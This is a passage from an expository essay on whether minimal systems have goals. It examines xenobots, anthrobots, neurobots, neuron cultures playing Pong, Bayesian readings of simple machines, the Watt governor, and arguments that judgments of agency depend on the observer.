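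The causal evidence is the weakest. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a maze in which the goal or the model was somewhere else. Changing one layer at the positions where the probes had read the map had no effect on the model's moves. The moves changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, either where the model was reading the maze or just before it gave its answer. Replacing everything the model has computed about the maze is close to giving it a different maze. By contrast, changing a single number in the maze network was often enough to redirect it.

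## Robots built from living cells

Xenobots, named after the frog *Xenopus laevis*, are balls of frog skin that swim around a dish. Anthrobots are similar balls of human airway cells. Researchers know what reward each small network received, even if the network learned to pursue something else, but nobody rewarded a xenobot for anything. Evolution never shaped its body either, and it usually has no neurons.

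Neither design nor evolutionary history clearly shows what a xenobot is for. We can ask what a thermostat's designer wanted it to do, or how a wasp's behaviour helped her ancestors to breed, but most xenobots have no task, and no ancestor ever had a xenobot's body. Their cells do have ancestors, though, and much of what xenobots do is what those cells have always done, only in an unusual setting.

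### Crawling and swimming

The earliest xenobots were designed to move as far as possible. In *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2020) used a computer to search for bodies that could do this. The program assembled random bodies from passive and contracting blocks, simulated each for ten seconds, and replaced the poor ones with altered copies of the better ones. The team ran this search 100 times and discarded designs that stopped working when the contractions came at random moments. They then built one of the remaining designs from frog embryo cells, carving the tissue to shape and embedding heart muscle where the design called for contraction.

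Six copies of this xenobot made 27 ten-minute runs and moved in the direction the simulation had predicted (p < 0.01). When the experimenters turned them upside down, they covered much less ground (p < 0.0001), as the simulated design did.

The upside-down runs resemble crossing a thermostat's wires, because the same contractions now had different effects, and the xenobots did not compensate. Ten minutes may be too short for a fair test of adaptation, but a simulation with no sensing or learning accounts for both results. By Kenton and colleagues' criterion, the better candidate for an agent is the search program together with the people who ran it, because the program found different designs when they asked for a body that could carry an object.

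Later xenobots form without being carved. A piece of skin-forming tissue cut from an early frog embryo closes into a ball within about half an hour. By the third day it has grown cilia, tiny beating hairs that push it through the water. It contains about 3,000 cells and lives for ten to fourteen days on the yolk stored in those cells.

The xenobots' swimming is less novel than their name suggests. In *Biological Robots* (Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues, 2023), the four scientists behind the xenobots give their separate views. Douglas Blackiston, who built them, says biologists have known for decades that the tissue they are made from moves by itself, and compares them to wind-up toys. Sam Kriegman adds that young tadpoles glide in the same way and at the same speed.

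Some of the behaviour looks more purposeful than that. Abramson and Levin (2021), in *Behaviorist approaches to investigating memory and learning*, show xenobots circling a speck of material, getting through mazes and passing along tubes. But a ball of cells whose cilia push harder on one side constantly veers towards the other. If it meets a speck on the inside of its turn, it can keep pressing against the speck and travel around it. The same bias can hold it against a maze wall and take it around the corners.

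Kriegman says that xenobots have no known mechanism linking what they sense to how they move. They sometimes seem to "decide" to turn round or to "examine" an object, but he points out that a bundle of motors with no sensors seems to do the same when something tips it into a new position. A maze experiment would give better evidence about goal-directedness if the xenobot more often chose the arm containing something it needed, whichever arm that was.

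*A cellular platform for the development of synthetic living machines* also reports a xenobot with a "writable molecular memory", a protein that changes permanently under a certain wavelength of light. An investigator can check the protein later to see whether the xenobot was exposed to that light. Photographic film has a memory in the same sense. The record would be relevant to goal-directedness only if it changed what the xenobot does next.

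### Closing a cut and gathering loose cells

Xenobots also heal. According to *AI-Driven Control Strategies for Biomimetic Robotics*, experimenters cut round xenobots about halfway through, and the wounds closed completely within 15 minutes. They became round again, and none died.

A xenobot that heals after being cut passes the persistence test, but so does a drop of oil that closes up after being cut halfway through. The xenobot does more than the drop, because its cells move towards the wound and the edges contract, but neither process requires a representation of the finished shape. Kriegman says that models of sticky particles blindly adhering are enough to explain the healing.

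A round xenobot is a poor test of goal-directedness because surface tension tends to pull cells into a ball anyway. The team has also carved xenobots with four legs. If one of these regrew a lost leg, stickiness between cells would be a much less likely explanation. So would normal frog development, which never produces that body.

*Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues, 2021) reports the most publicised result, which concerns copying. Swimming xenobots sweep loose particles into piles, and the experimenters replaced those particles with loose frog stem cells. Twelve xenobots pushed some of these cells together, and piles of at least 50 cells could develop over five days into new swimming balls. The experimenters moved the offspring to a fresh dish with more loose cells, where they could make piles of their own.

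In four of five trials, reproduction stopped after one generation, and in the other after two. The offspring were smaller in each generation, until they were too small to swim. When the experimenters left the loose cells alone in a dish, no offspring formed at any density they tried, so the parents' movement was necessary.

The team then used a computer search to find parent shapes that would keep the process going longer. The best one they could build was a C, whose mouth collects cells as it swims. Round parents averaged 1.2 generations, while C-shaped parents averaged three across three trials, even though fungus cut one of the three short. Their offspring were bigger but round, so they did not inherit the improved shape.

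The hypothesis that xenobots are trying to reproduce predicts that they will pile up cells, but not that they will pile up particles, which could never become offspring. The particle experiments were in effect a rough version of Kenton and colleagues' test for a goal, and the xenobots made piles anyway. A broom would also gather both cells and particles, and a broom with a curved head would gather more.

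### Human airway cells turned inside out

Each anthrobot grows from a single cell taken from an adult human airway. In *Motile Living Biobots Self‐Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells*, Gumuskaya, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) grew the cells in a gel for two weeks, which produced hollow balls with cilia on the inside. They then dissolved the gel and kept the balls in liquid in dishes that cells do not stick to. Within about a week, the cilia were on the outside and many balls could swim.

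About half of the 2,281 balls did not move during the following three weeks. The rest swam at 5 to 50 micrometres per second, and a drug that stops cilia greatly reduced their movement.

To see whether anthrobots have distinct ways of moving, the team filmed about 200 of them for five hours, cut the paths into 30-second pieces and used an algorithm to sort the pieces by shape. The last column of the table converts the chance of continuing into an average duration, assuming this chance stays the same from one piece to the next.

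| Type of movement | Share of pieces | Chance that the next piece is the same type | Average duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | 32% | 92.1% | 6.3 minutes |
| Straight | 36% | 80.0% | 2.5 minutes |
| Curved | 19% | 75.3% | 2.0 minutes |
| Mixed | 13% | 39.6% | 50 seconds |

The robots' bodies explain why they keep swimming straight or in circles for several minutes better than the pursuit of a goal does. When the team compared movement with shape, about 85% of the straight swimmers belonged to a group with cilia all over, and 88% of the circling ones belonged to a group with cilia bunched to one side. Cilia on one side can keep a robot circling without any goal, just as a rowing boat with all its oars on one side goes in circles.

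The team also put anthrobots into scratches in a sheet of human neurons. Among the 13 whose movements they could analyse in detail, those that turned a moderate amount followed the edge of the scratch most closely. Those that turned little hardly touched the edges, while those that turned a lot spun in place or veered away. We would expect this pattern if each anthrobot kept to its usual amount of turning and the scratch merely got in its way. An anthrobot trying to follow the edge would adjust how much it turned.

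In a further experiment, the team let anthrobots fuse into larger clumps and placed a clump across the scratch as a bridge. Five of ten bridges stayed attached to both sides for three days, and neurons had unexpectedly grown across the gap beneath all five. The new growth was about as dense as the undamaged sheet, while the rest of the scratch stayed much emptier. A piece of agarose, a jelly made from seaweed, did not have this effect.

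The agarose result shows that a passive weight isn't enough to make the neurons grow. It doesn't show that the clump has to be an anthrobot, or even has to move, because any living tissue might release substances that help neurons grow. A comparison with a clump of the same cells with stopped cilia would help test whether movement matters. The selection of bridges also matters, because new growth underneath may have helped hold those five in place. Gumuskaya and colleagues say they do not know the mechanism.

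The experimenters chose the site and laid the bridge there, and the neurons grew. The anthrobots could have helped with this repair without aiming at it, as a splint helps a bone to heal. The result therefore doesn't show that they set out to repair the neurons, as headlines about robots that heal wounds suggest.

### Testing a biobot as psychologists test a rat

Most of these mechanical accounts come from watching. Abramson and Levin propose to go further and test biobots with the methods of behaviourism, the tradition in psychology that studies learning through what an animal does. Its methods don't presuppose a brain or a familiar body, so they suit a construct that nobody has seen before. The authors recommend beginning with the simplest kinds of learning:

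- Habituation is a weakening response to a stimulus that keeps recurring, and sensitisation is a strengthening one.
- Classical conditioning is the Pavlovian training that researchers used on bees and crickets. The experimenter can use two signals, follow only one of them with the important event, and compare the responses.
- In instrumental conditioning, the consequences of an action change how often or how quickly the subject does it. A runway or a maze is enough, provided that the subject can move.
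- In operant conditioning, the action is an arbitrary one, such as pressing a lever. For a subject with no limbs, a substitute might be a reward after every fifth run along the runway.

Suppose a xenobot slows down whenever a lamp flashes, and the effect fades by the twentieth flash. It may have habituated, or it may be running out of energy. Abramson and Levin suggest a more demanding test, in which the experimenter changes the background once the response has faded, for instance by moving the subject from a round dish to a square one. If the response returns, exhaustion is an unlikely explanation.

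Even a clear case of habituation would be little evidence of goals. Many devices respond less after repeated use, and the memristors in Kagan and colleagues' simulations change their response with their history. Instrumental conditioning is a more direct test, because the subject has to change its behavior based on the results of its actions. The thermostat that redraws its policy after each failure would pass this test, unlike an ordinary thermostat.

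Tests of instrumental learning need a reward, and it is hard to find one for a xenobot. A hungry rat will work for food, but a xenobot never has to look for food because it carries its whole supply inside it. If nothing in the dish matters to it, it will fail every such test even if it can learn. Abramson and Levin accept that choosing a stimulus for a new kind of creature is largely trial and error. Anthrobots allow more time for this because they live for 45 to 60 days.

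In 2021, Abramson and Levin described the learning capacity of xenobots as unknown. In 2023, Gumuskaya and colleagues still listed preferences and primitive learning among the open questions about anthrobots. Learning in either construct would be an important finding, but it can't yet serve as evidence that they have goals.

### Adding neurons

A living robot with neurons might seem more promising to test for goal-directedness. *Engineered Living Systems With Self‐Organizing Neural Networks* (Fotowat, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes "neurobots", made by placing clumps of future nerve cells inside the frog tissue before it closed into a ball. The cells became neurons, grew branches through the ball and towards its surface, and were active while it swam. Each neurobot was wired differently.

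The team filmed 46 neurobots and 48 ordinary xenobots for half an hour each. The two groups did not differ significantly in the distance they covered, their average speed or how much of the dish they crossed. But neurobots were idle less often, and their paths were more complex (p = 0.039). The complexity measure counts the distinct rhythms in a path, so a steady circle scores 1 and a path made of several overlapping loops scores more.

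A control group of "sham" neurobots contained a similar implant of cells that had not become neurons. Their paths were also somewhat more complex than those of ordinary xenobots, though not significantly so. Fotowat and colleagues therefore attribute at least part of the increase to something other than nerve signals. One candidate is the cilia that propel the neurobots. Neurobots with denser nerve growth had fewer ciliated cells for their size, so neurons could change how a neurobot swims just by changing where its cilia are.

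They next tried a drug that causes seizures in animals by blocking a signal that quiets neurons. The drug made the paths simpler in 14 of 16 ordinary xenobots. Among the 16 neurobots, some paths became simpler and others more complex, and the difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.01). Moving the constructs to another dish without the drug produced no such difference. This is the best evidence that the neurons influence movement, but it is indirect. The drug clearly affects something besides neurons, since its effect was most consistent in the ordinary xenobots, which have no neurons.

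Complexity of movement is also an odd measure of goal-directedness, since a construct that swam straight to food every time would have a very simple path. A better test would present the same neurobot with the same stimulus in different places. Light may be a suitable stimulus, because genes that frogs normally use only in their eyes were unusually active in neurobots. Fotowat and colleagues plan to find out whether light changes how neurobots move. Even if it does, the neurobots may be no more goal-directed than a simple light-seeking vehicle.

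### Does talk of goals help anyone build them?

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University and a co-author of nearly all this work, defends goal language on practical grounds. In his part of the essay by Blackiston and colleagues, he calls cells an "agential material", meaning one whose parts have preferred states and some ability to reach them. An engineer working with steel has to specify where everything goes, but one working with cells can get better results by changing their surroundings and letting them do the rest, much as a trainer shapes an animal's behaviour. On this view, it is right to treat a system as having goals to the extent that doing so improves prediction and control.

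Levin's claim is mostly about how cells build a body rather than how the body swims, so showing that a xenobot swims blindly doesn't refute it. Experiments could also support the claim. Levin and his co-authors invite readers to register predictions in advance of what such cells will do in new circumstances. If people who reason from the cells' goals predicted better than people who reason from the mechanisms, Levin would have a strong case.

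So far, the successes in control have come from mechanical reasoning. Researchers found the C-shaped xenobot with a physical simulation of piles and pushing. Gumuskaya and colleagues got the cilia to the outside by putting their anthrobots in a thinner medium, where they guessed the cells would rearrange themselves. That was control by changing the surroundings, as Levin recommends, but the guess was about stickiness and viscosity, and it didn't require assuming that the cells had goals.

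James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne make a wider objection, that biological agency is a concept without a research programme. Xenobots are a partial answer, because people who talk about agency have produced new experiments with them. It is harder to show that the concept of agency helped produce them. Levin concedes that once someone has discovered what the cells can do, known features such as cilia and adhesive proteins explain it. He replies, correctly, that nobody predicted it from those features, though nobody predicted it from the cells' goals either.

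Blackiston is blunter than most outside critics. He says that some press reports credited the constructs with cognition, which the data do not support, and that he has had his name taken off several articles. Levin says in the same essay that nobody on the team has yet made a claim about how much agency xenobots have. He thinks people are bad at recognising intelligence in anything that doesn't move around like an animal. He may be right, although the evidence from cartoons of triangles suggests that people are at least as likely to see intelligence where there is none.

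López-Díaz and Gershenson use xenobots more modestly, to stress-test a theory of agency rather than to support it. They prefer the term "neomachines" to "organisms", "robots" or "agents". A designer gives a conventional machine its sensors, range of actions and standard of success, whereas much of a xenobot's behaviour comes from how its cells organise themselves.

Xenobots seem well suited to testing criteria for goal-directedness because they separate conditions that usually occur together. A bacterium repairs itself, feeds itself and steers, whereas a xenobot repairs itself but lives on stored yolk and, as far as anyone knows, doesn't steer. Proponents of a theory that makes self-repair the mark of agency therefore have to decide whether self-repair alone is enough. Trying to classify a xenobot can reveal that their answer is vague, but it can't show which answer is correct.

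### Neurons connected to a game

Xenobots have a body but no task. Neurons growing in a dish can't move, and Fotowat and colleagues note that they can perform tasks only when electrodes connect them to a computer or a robot. The experimenters then have to decide which signals count as "left" and what should happen after a success.

Cortical Labs, an Australian company, reported in 2022 that human and rodent neurons had learned to play the video game Pong. Electrodes stimulated the culture according to where the ball was, and the culture's activity moved the paddle. The neurons received a predictable stimulus when the paddle hit the ball and an unpredictable one when it missed. The researchers saw apparent learning within five minutes, but not in their control conditions. In further runs, they found that the learning depended on the feedback.

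The controls matter because a culture might become more active during any game, and a more active culture might move its paddle more and hit more balls by accident. A stricter control would give a second culture the same stimuli at the same times as the first, regardless of how the second moved its paddle. If only the first improved, the improvement would have to come from the link between action and result.

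Even if the cultures did learn, it doesn't follow that their goal was to hit the ball. According to the theory behind the experiment, neurons act in ways that make their input more predictable. Hitting the ball was only a means to that, because the experimenters gave a regular stimulus after hits. If they had given it after misses instead, the theory implies that the cultures would have learned to miss. An observer who saw only the screen would then have concluded that they played badly.

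The set-up makes it unusually easy to test whether the culture can adapt when the effects of its actions are reversed. The experimenters could swap the signals for "up" and "down" in the software, without touching the cells. If the culture got worse at the game and then recovered, it would have adapted as the flies with reversed steering did. A second swap would test whether it could do so again.

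## Whether verdicts depend on the observer's choices

Neurons trained to miss the ball in Pong would be failing if judged by the score but succeeding if judged by the stimuli they received. Some researchers think that all verdicts about goals likewise depend on choices the observer has to make, because nothing in the system determines them.

### A goal for every behaviour

The simplest argument for this view is that any behaviour at all is the best way to achieve some goal. A utility function that shows this takes two lines:

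u = 1 if the system does exactly what it in fact does

u = 0 if it does anything else

Under this construction, a stone gets the full score by lying still. Two essays from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, discuss other cases. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* applies the construction to a creature that twitches on the ground, and *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* applies it to whole histories of behaviour. Both discuss the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's objection to an argument that advanced AI systems will pursue goals. The argument was that any system whose choices are coherent acts as if it were maximising expected utility. Shah answered that the twitching creature also acts this way, so such behaviour is no sign of a goal.

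Knowing what the system would do in other situations doesn't remove the problem, because the utility function can assign the highest utility to whatever the system would do in each of them. One response is to restrict what the function may depend on, as MacDermott and colleagues do when they exclude the system's own actions. Another is to penalise complicated goals, but this works badly on minimal systems, because a goal written to fit their behaviour can be very short, such as "lie still" for the stone.

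Kenton and colleagues' criterion is stricter because it requires a system to adapt when its actions begin to have different effects. A system whose only goal was to do what it already does would have no reason to adapt, so a made-to-order goal never passes, but neither does the thermostat. Each of these ways of excluding made-to-order goals still requires the observer to choose which outcomes count, how to measure complexity or which changes to try.

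### Reading a machine's states as beliefs

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, ask when an observer can consistently read a machine's internal states as beliefs about a world hidden from it. The observer gives each state a set of probabilities for some hypotheses. The observer also gives the machine a model, which states how likely each input is under each hypothesis. Whenever an input moves the machine to a new state, the probabilities for that state must be the ones that Bayes' rule requires:

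new belief in h = old belief in h × P(input | h) / P(input)

Here P(input) is the average of P(input | h) over all the hypotheses, weighted by the old beliefs.

One of their examples is a counter that goes up by one for one kind of input and down by one for the other. Suppose the inputs are cold and warm readings, and the hypotheses are that the house is usually cold or usually warm. The middle column shows the beliefs that correspond to the counter's states if "usually" means three readings in four, as in their version. The last column shows the beliefs if it means two in three.

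| Cold readings minus warm ones | Belief in "usually cold" (three in four) | Belief in "usually cold" (two in three) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.89 |

Both columns obey Bayes' rule at every step, so nothing inside the counter determines whether it is 90% or 80% sure after two cold readings. Its beliefs don't have to be true either, because the condition concerns only the machine. It would still hold if someone put the counter in a house where the readings follow a completely different pattern.

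But the observer can't choose just any interpretation. After 60 cold and 40 warm readings, the counter is in the same state as after 20 cold readings and no warm ones, so the observer can't interpret it as knowing the proportion of cold readings. A machine that counts cold and warm readings separately can have that knowledge. If both counts start at one, the observer can interpret the machine as estimating the proportion at 0.60 in the first case and 0.95 in the second.

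A machine with a single internal state, such as a stone, has the same "belief" whatever happens to it. Bayes' rule allows this only if any given input is equally likely under every hypothesis the machine takes seriously, so the machine can't learn anything from its inputs.

The condition is fragile. McCarthy's thermostat stores whether the heat is on, so it has two states. Suppose that at each step a stray spark has a one-in-a-billion chance of putting the switch in the wrong position. Every input can now lead to either state. Bayes' rule gives only one new belief for a given old belief and input, so both states must have that belief. Virgo and colleagues prove that any finite machine in which every such transition is possible, however improbable, has the same belief in every state. Real switches are never perfectly reliable, so on a strict reading they may have no beliefs that ever change.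 Virgo and colleagues expect similar conditions to exist for approximate reasoning, which would presumably tolerate a rare spark.

The condition is too lenient about surprises. If an observer interprets a state as certainty that the house is cold and that only cold readings can occur, Bayes' rule doesn't specify what the machine should believe after a warm reading. Any response is then consistent, so the observer can explain a malfunction as a response to a reading the machine considered impossible.

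### Adding goals to beliefs

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) adds goals to this account. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the true state of the world is hidden.) An observer can read a machine as an agent if its states update like beliefs and its action is always the best one given those beliefs and some reward. In the paper's example, the machine stores a number between 0 and 1. It takes one action if the number is below 0.1188 and another if it is above, much as a thermostat compares a temperature with its setting. The number can be read as the probability that the world is in a particular state, and with suitable rewards the machine's choices are optimal.

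The machine never observes these rewards, which exist only in the observer's description. How the machine came about doesn't matter either, though it does under Kenton and colleagues' criterion when the makers are included.

McGregor and colleagues consider only what a system would do after every possible series of inputs, and ignore its internal states. The observer imagines an environment for the system and attributes to the system the goal of making some event happen at least once. This attribution is permissible if no other behaviour would make the event more likely in that environment.

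Under this account, beliefs and goals are hard to separate. In one example, a system either succeeds at its first step and enters situation X, or fails and enters situation Y, and it can't tell which. Action A would bring another success in X, while action B would bring a first success in Y. A second success is worth nothing, so the system should choose B even if it enters X nine times out of ten. Two different descriptions then fit everything the system does. An observer could say that it is certain it is in Y, or that it gives Y a probability of only 0.1 but doesn't care about succeeding twice.

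McGregor and colleagues also prove that only a deterministic system can be the uniquely best one for some goal. If tossing a coin between heating and not heating is best, both actions must be equally good, so a device that always takes the same action would do just as well. But if the observer assumes that the device has no memory, a coin-tossing device can also be uniquely best for some goal. Suppose the goal is met only if the device heats after one cold reading and stays off after the next. Without memory, the device can't tell the two readings apart, so it always fails if it follows a fixed rule. If it tosses a coin each time, it succeeds one time in four, which is the best it can do.

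### The Watt governor

The Watt governor has been a test case for internal models since the 1990s. As *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) describes it, the flywheel of a steam engine turns a vertical spindle with two metal balls attached. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine.

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that the governor does this without representing anything. A computer doing the same job would measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate a correction and adjust the valve. The governor has no such steps. The angle of its arms does vary with the engine's speed, but many things vary together without one representing the other. The arms and the engine also influence each other continuously, so the angle reliably indicates the speed only when the engine is running steadily.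 The philosopher William Bechtel replied that the angle does represent the speed.

*Representation in Dynamical Systems* attributes much of the discomfort with Bechtel's view to the way the governor's parts push and pull one another. This is a weak reason to reject the view, since the metal strip in an old thermostat also works by pushing on a contact, and engineers still say that the strip measures the temperature.

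Manuel Baltieri, Christopher Buckley and Jelle Bruineberg have since shown that the governor can be described as inferring and predicting. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove something similar for every successful regulator. The observer chooses which combinations of regulator and surroundings count as success. The regulator is successful if some of these combinations form a set that the pair never leaves once in it. Each state of the regulator then counts as a belief that the surroundings are in one of the conditions paired with that state in the set. These beliefs specify which conditions are possible, without assigning them probabilities.

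A governor with three arm positions and three engine speeds is enough to show how this works. High arms make the valve narrow, which lowers the speed by one notch per step. Low arms make it wide, which raises the speed by one notch, and middle arms leave it half open, which has no effect. The arms lag slightly, so at each step they move to the position that matches the speed at the start of that step. Success means that the speed never strays more than one notch from the correct one. If the engine starts fast with the arms in the middle, it goes through this cycle again and again:

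| Step | Arms | Speed | Valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | middle | fast | half open |
| 2 | high | fast | narrow |
| 3 | high | correct | narrow |
| 4 | middle | slow | half open |
| 5 | low | slow | wide |
| 6 | low | correct | wide |

Engineers call this hunting, and real governors do it too. If the engine instead starts at the correct speed with the arms in the middle, nothing changes. The observer can choose the group to be this steady combination alone, the six combinations in the cycle, or all seven. Arms in the middle mean that the speed is correct if the group is the steady combination, and wrong if it is the cycle. If the group is all seven, any speed is possible when the arms are in the middle.

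Even after choosing the boundary and the definition of success, an observer can therefore read the same arm position in three ways. However, no choice makes high arms mean that the engine is slow, because that combination would take the speed out of range at the next step and so can't belong to any of the groups.

The theorem applies equally to a doorstop, which has only one state, so the belief attributed to it never changes. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and doubt that anyone should take it seriously. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. The small governor is somewhere between the two.

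*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) distinguishes being a model from having one. According to the paper, the governor is best thought of as being a model of its surroundings, from an outside observer's point of view. Saying that a system has a model is justified if this leads to new, testable predictions. It doesn't for the small governor, because the rules already predict everything. In the fly, by contrast, the hypothesis that FC2 activity sets a goal direction let the experimenters predict roughly which way a fly would walk when they aimed the laser.

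### Four choices about a thermostat

Abel and colleagues make the general case that agency depends on the observer. They divide Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of agency into four conditions and argue that each requires a choice that the system doesn't determine. They call the set of four choices a reference frame. They discuss a thermostat's boundary and goal, and the other two conditions are also easy to apply to it.

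An observer could draw the thermostat's boundary around just the sensor and the switch, or include the heater or even the room. Niels Bohr similarly noted that a stick someone is holding can belong either to the person or to the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. The choice of boundary also affects measurements, as it did for the score of the thermostat with an unreliable sensor.

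*Source of action.* This criterion requires a system to be the source of its own actions, as a bird is the source of its wingbeats. Abel and colleagues point out that the results of Kenton and colleagues' method for finding agents depend on the choice of variables. If a model of a thermostat includes only the room's temperature and the heater, a cold room causes heating. If the dial is also a variable, a room at 19 °C gets heat at one setting and none at another, so part of the cause lies inside the thermostat.

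The observer needs a principle to separate meaningful goals from silly ones, such as a rock's goal of convincing everybody that it is a rock. For the thermostat, the observer has to use that principle to decide whether keeping the heater on is a goal or a fault.

*Adaptation.* The working thermostat changes its action when the reading changes, which counts as adaptation if any change in output does. But it always gives the same response to the same reading, so it can also be described as following a fixed rule and never adapting. In 1963 the engineer Lotfi Zadeh argued that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so the useful question is what it adapts to.

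The argument proves less than it seems to. The thermostat's action varies with the reading, but its rule does not vary with experience, and both facts hold whoever the observer is. "Adaptation" can refer to either kind of variation, so saying which one is meant removes the problem. Moving the boundary changes which system is under discussion, so a different verdict is no more puzzling than a different weight. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply about the boundary and say that their case doesn't rest on the boundary alone.

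The condition about goals is harder to settle this way, because two people can agree on the boundary, the variables and everything the thermostat would do, and still disagree about whether "keep the heater on" is a real goal.

### Whether an objective measure is possible

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that researchers borrow Dennett's idea of a goal as a useful explanation, then treat their scores as if they had detected something inside the system. On Dennett's account, several explanations can be equally good if each predicts well in its own context. A score therefore measures only how well a modelling framework fits a system. This is a fair warning about how people describe their results, but how well a stated framework fits a stated system is still objective, and anyone can check the calculation.

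Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that the usual measures fail when agents respond to one another. Suppose two mice are competing for the same cheese and one walks away. The other has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move now depends on how the other decides, and the calculations needed grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This shows that goal-directedness can be very hard to measure, but something hard to measure can still be objective, like the number of grains of sand on a beach. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent.

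Their alternative is to simulate many interacting agents and watch for features such as persistence, without assuming that anything inside an agent represents a goal. This avoids some assumptions about minds, but the observer still has to decide what the simulated world contains and which patterns count as persistence. In the earlier bowl example, the persistence score also depended on how the measurer treated the slope.

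Kagan and colleagues object that frame-dependence makes agency a property of a perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. That would be a problem, particularly for anyone who wants to base moral or legal duties on agency, but it doesn't show that agency isn't frame-dependent. Their own three classes have a similar problem, since the adaptive memristor falls in Class II or Class III depending on what an observer counts as part of its state.

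A better reply is that a measure can be relative and still exact. A sleeping passenger on a train is at rest relative to the seat and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Both figures are objective, and a simple rule converts one into the other. Measures of goal-directedness have no comparable rule. Knowing a thermostat's score for keeping the room in range doesn't let us work out whether it would adapt to crossed wires. Abel and colleagues also leave a mathematical definition of a reference frame to future work, so most of the comparison with physics still has to be worked out.

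Some results from the work on beliefs do hold for every observer. No observer can read a device with one state as learning anything, or the counter as knowing a proportion. Virgo and colleagues say that the observer chooses the reading, but that the patterns in the system that make it possible are real. They suggest relying less on the observer by either studying every possible boundary, goal and reading, or scoring the alternatives against one another. An exhaustive study may be practical for minimal systems. The small governor has only three readings for its definition of success, and finding them all took a few lines.

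Even with a complete list, an observer must still choose which reading to adopt, and the reason for asking often determines the choice. Someone buying a thermostat wants to know whether it will keep the room in range, and by that standard a stuck switch fails. An engineer who plans to replace the heater with a cooler needs to know whether the thermostat would adapt, and it wouldn't. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to this kind of practical use, provided people state their assumptions and apply the measures only where they fit. If the buyer and the engineer agree on both answers and still disagree about whether the thermostat really has a goal, further tests on the thermostat are unlikely to resolve their disagreement.
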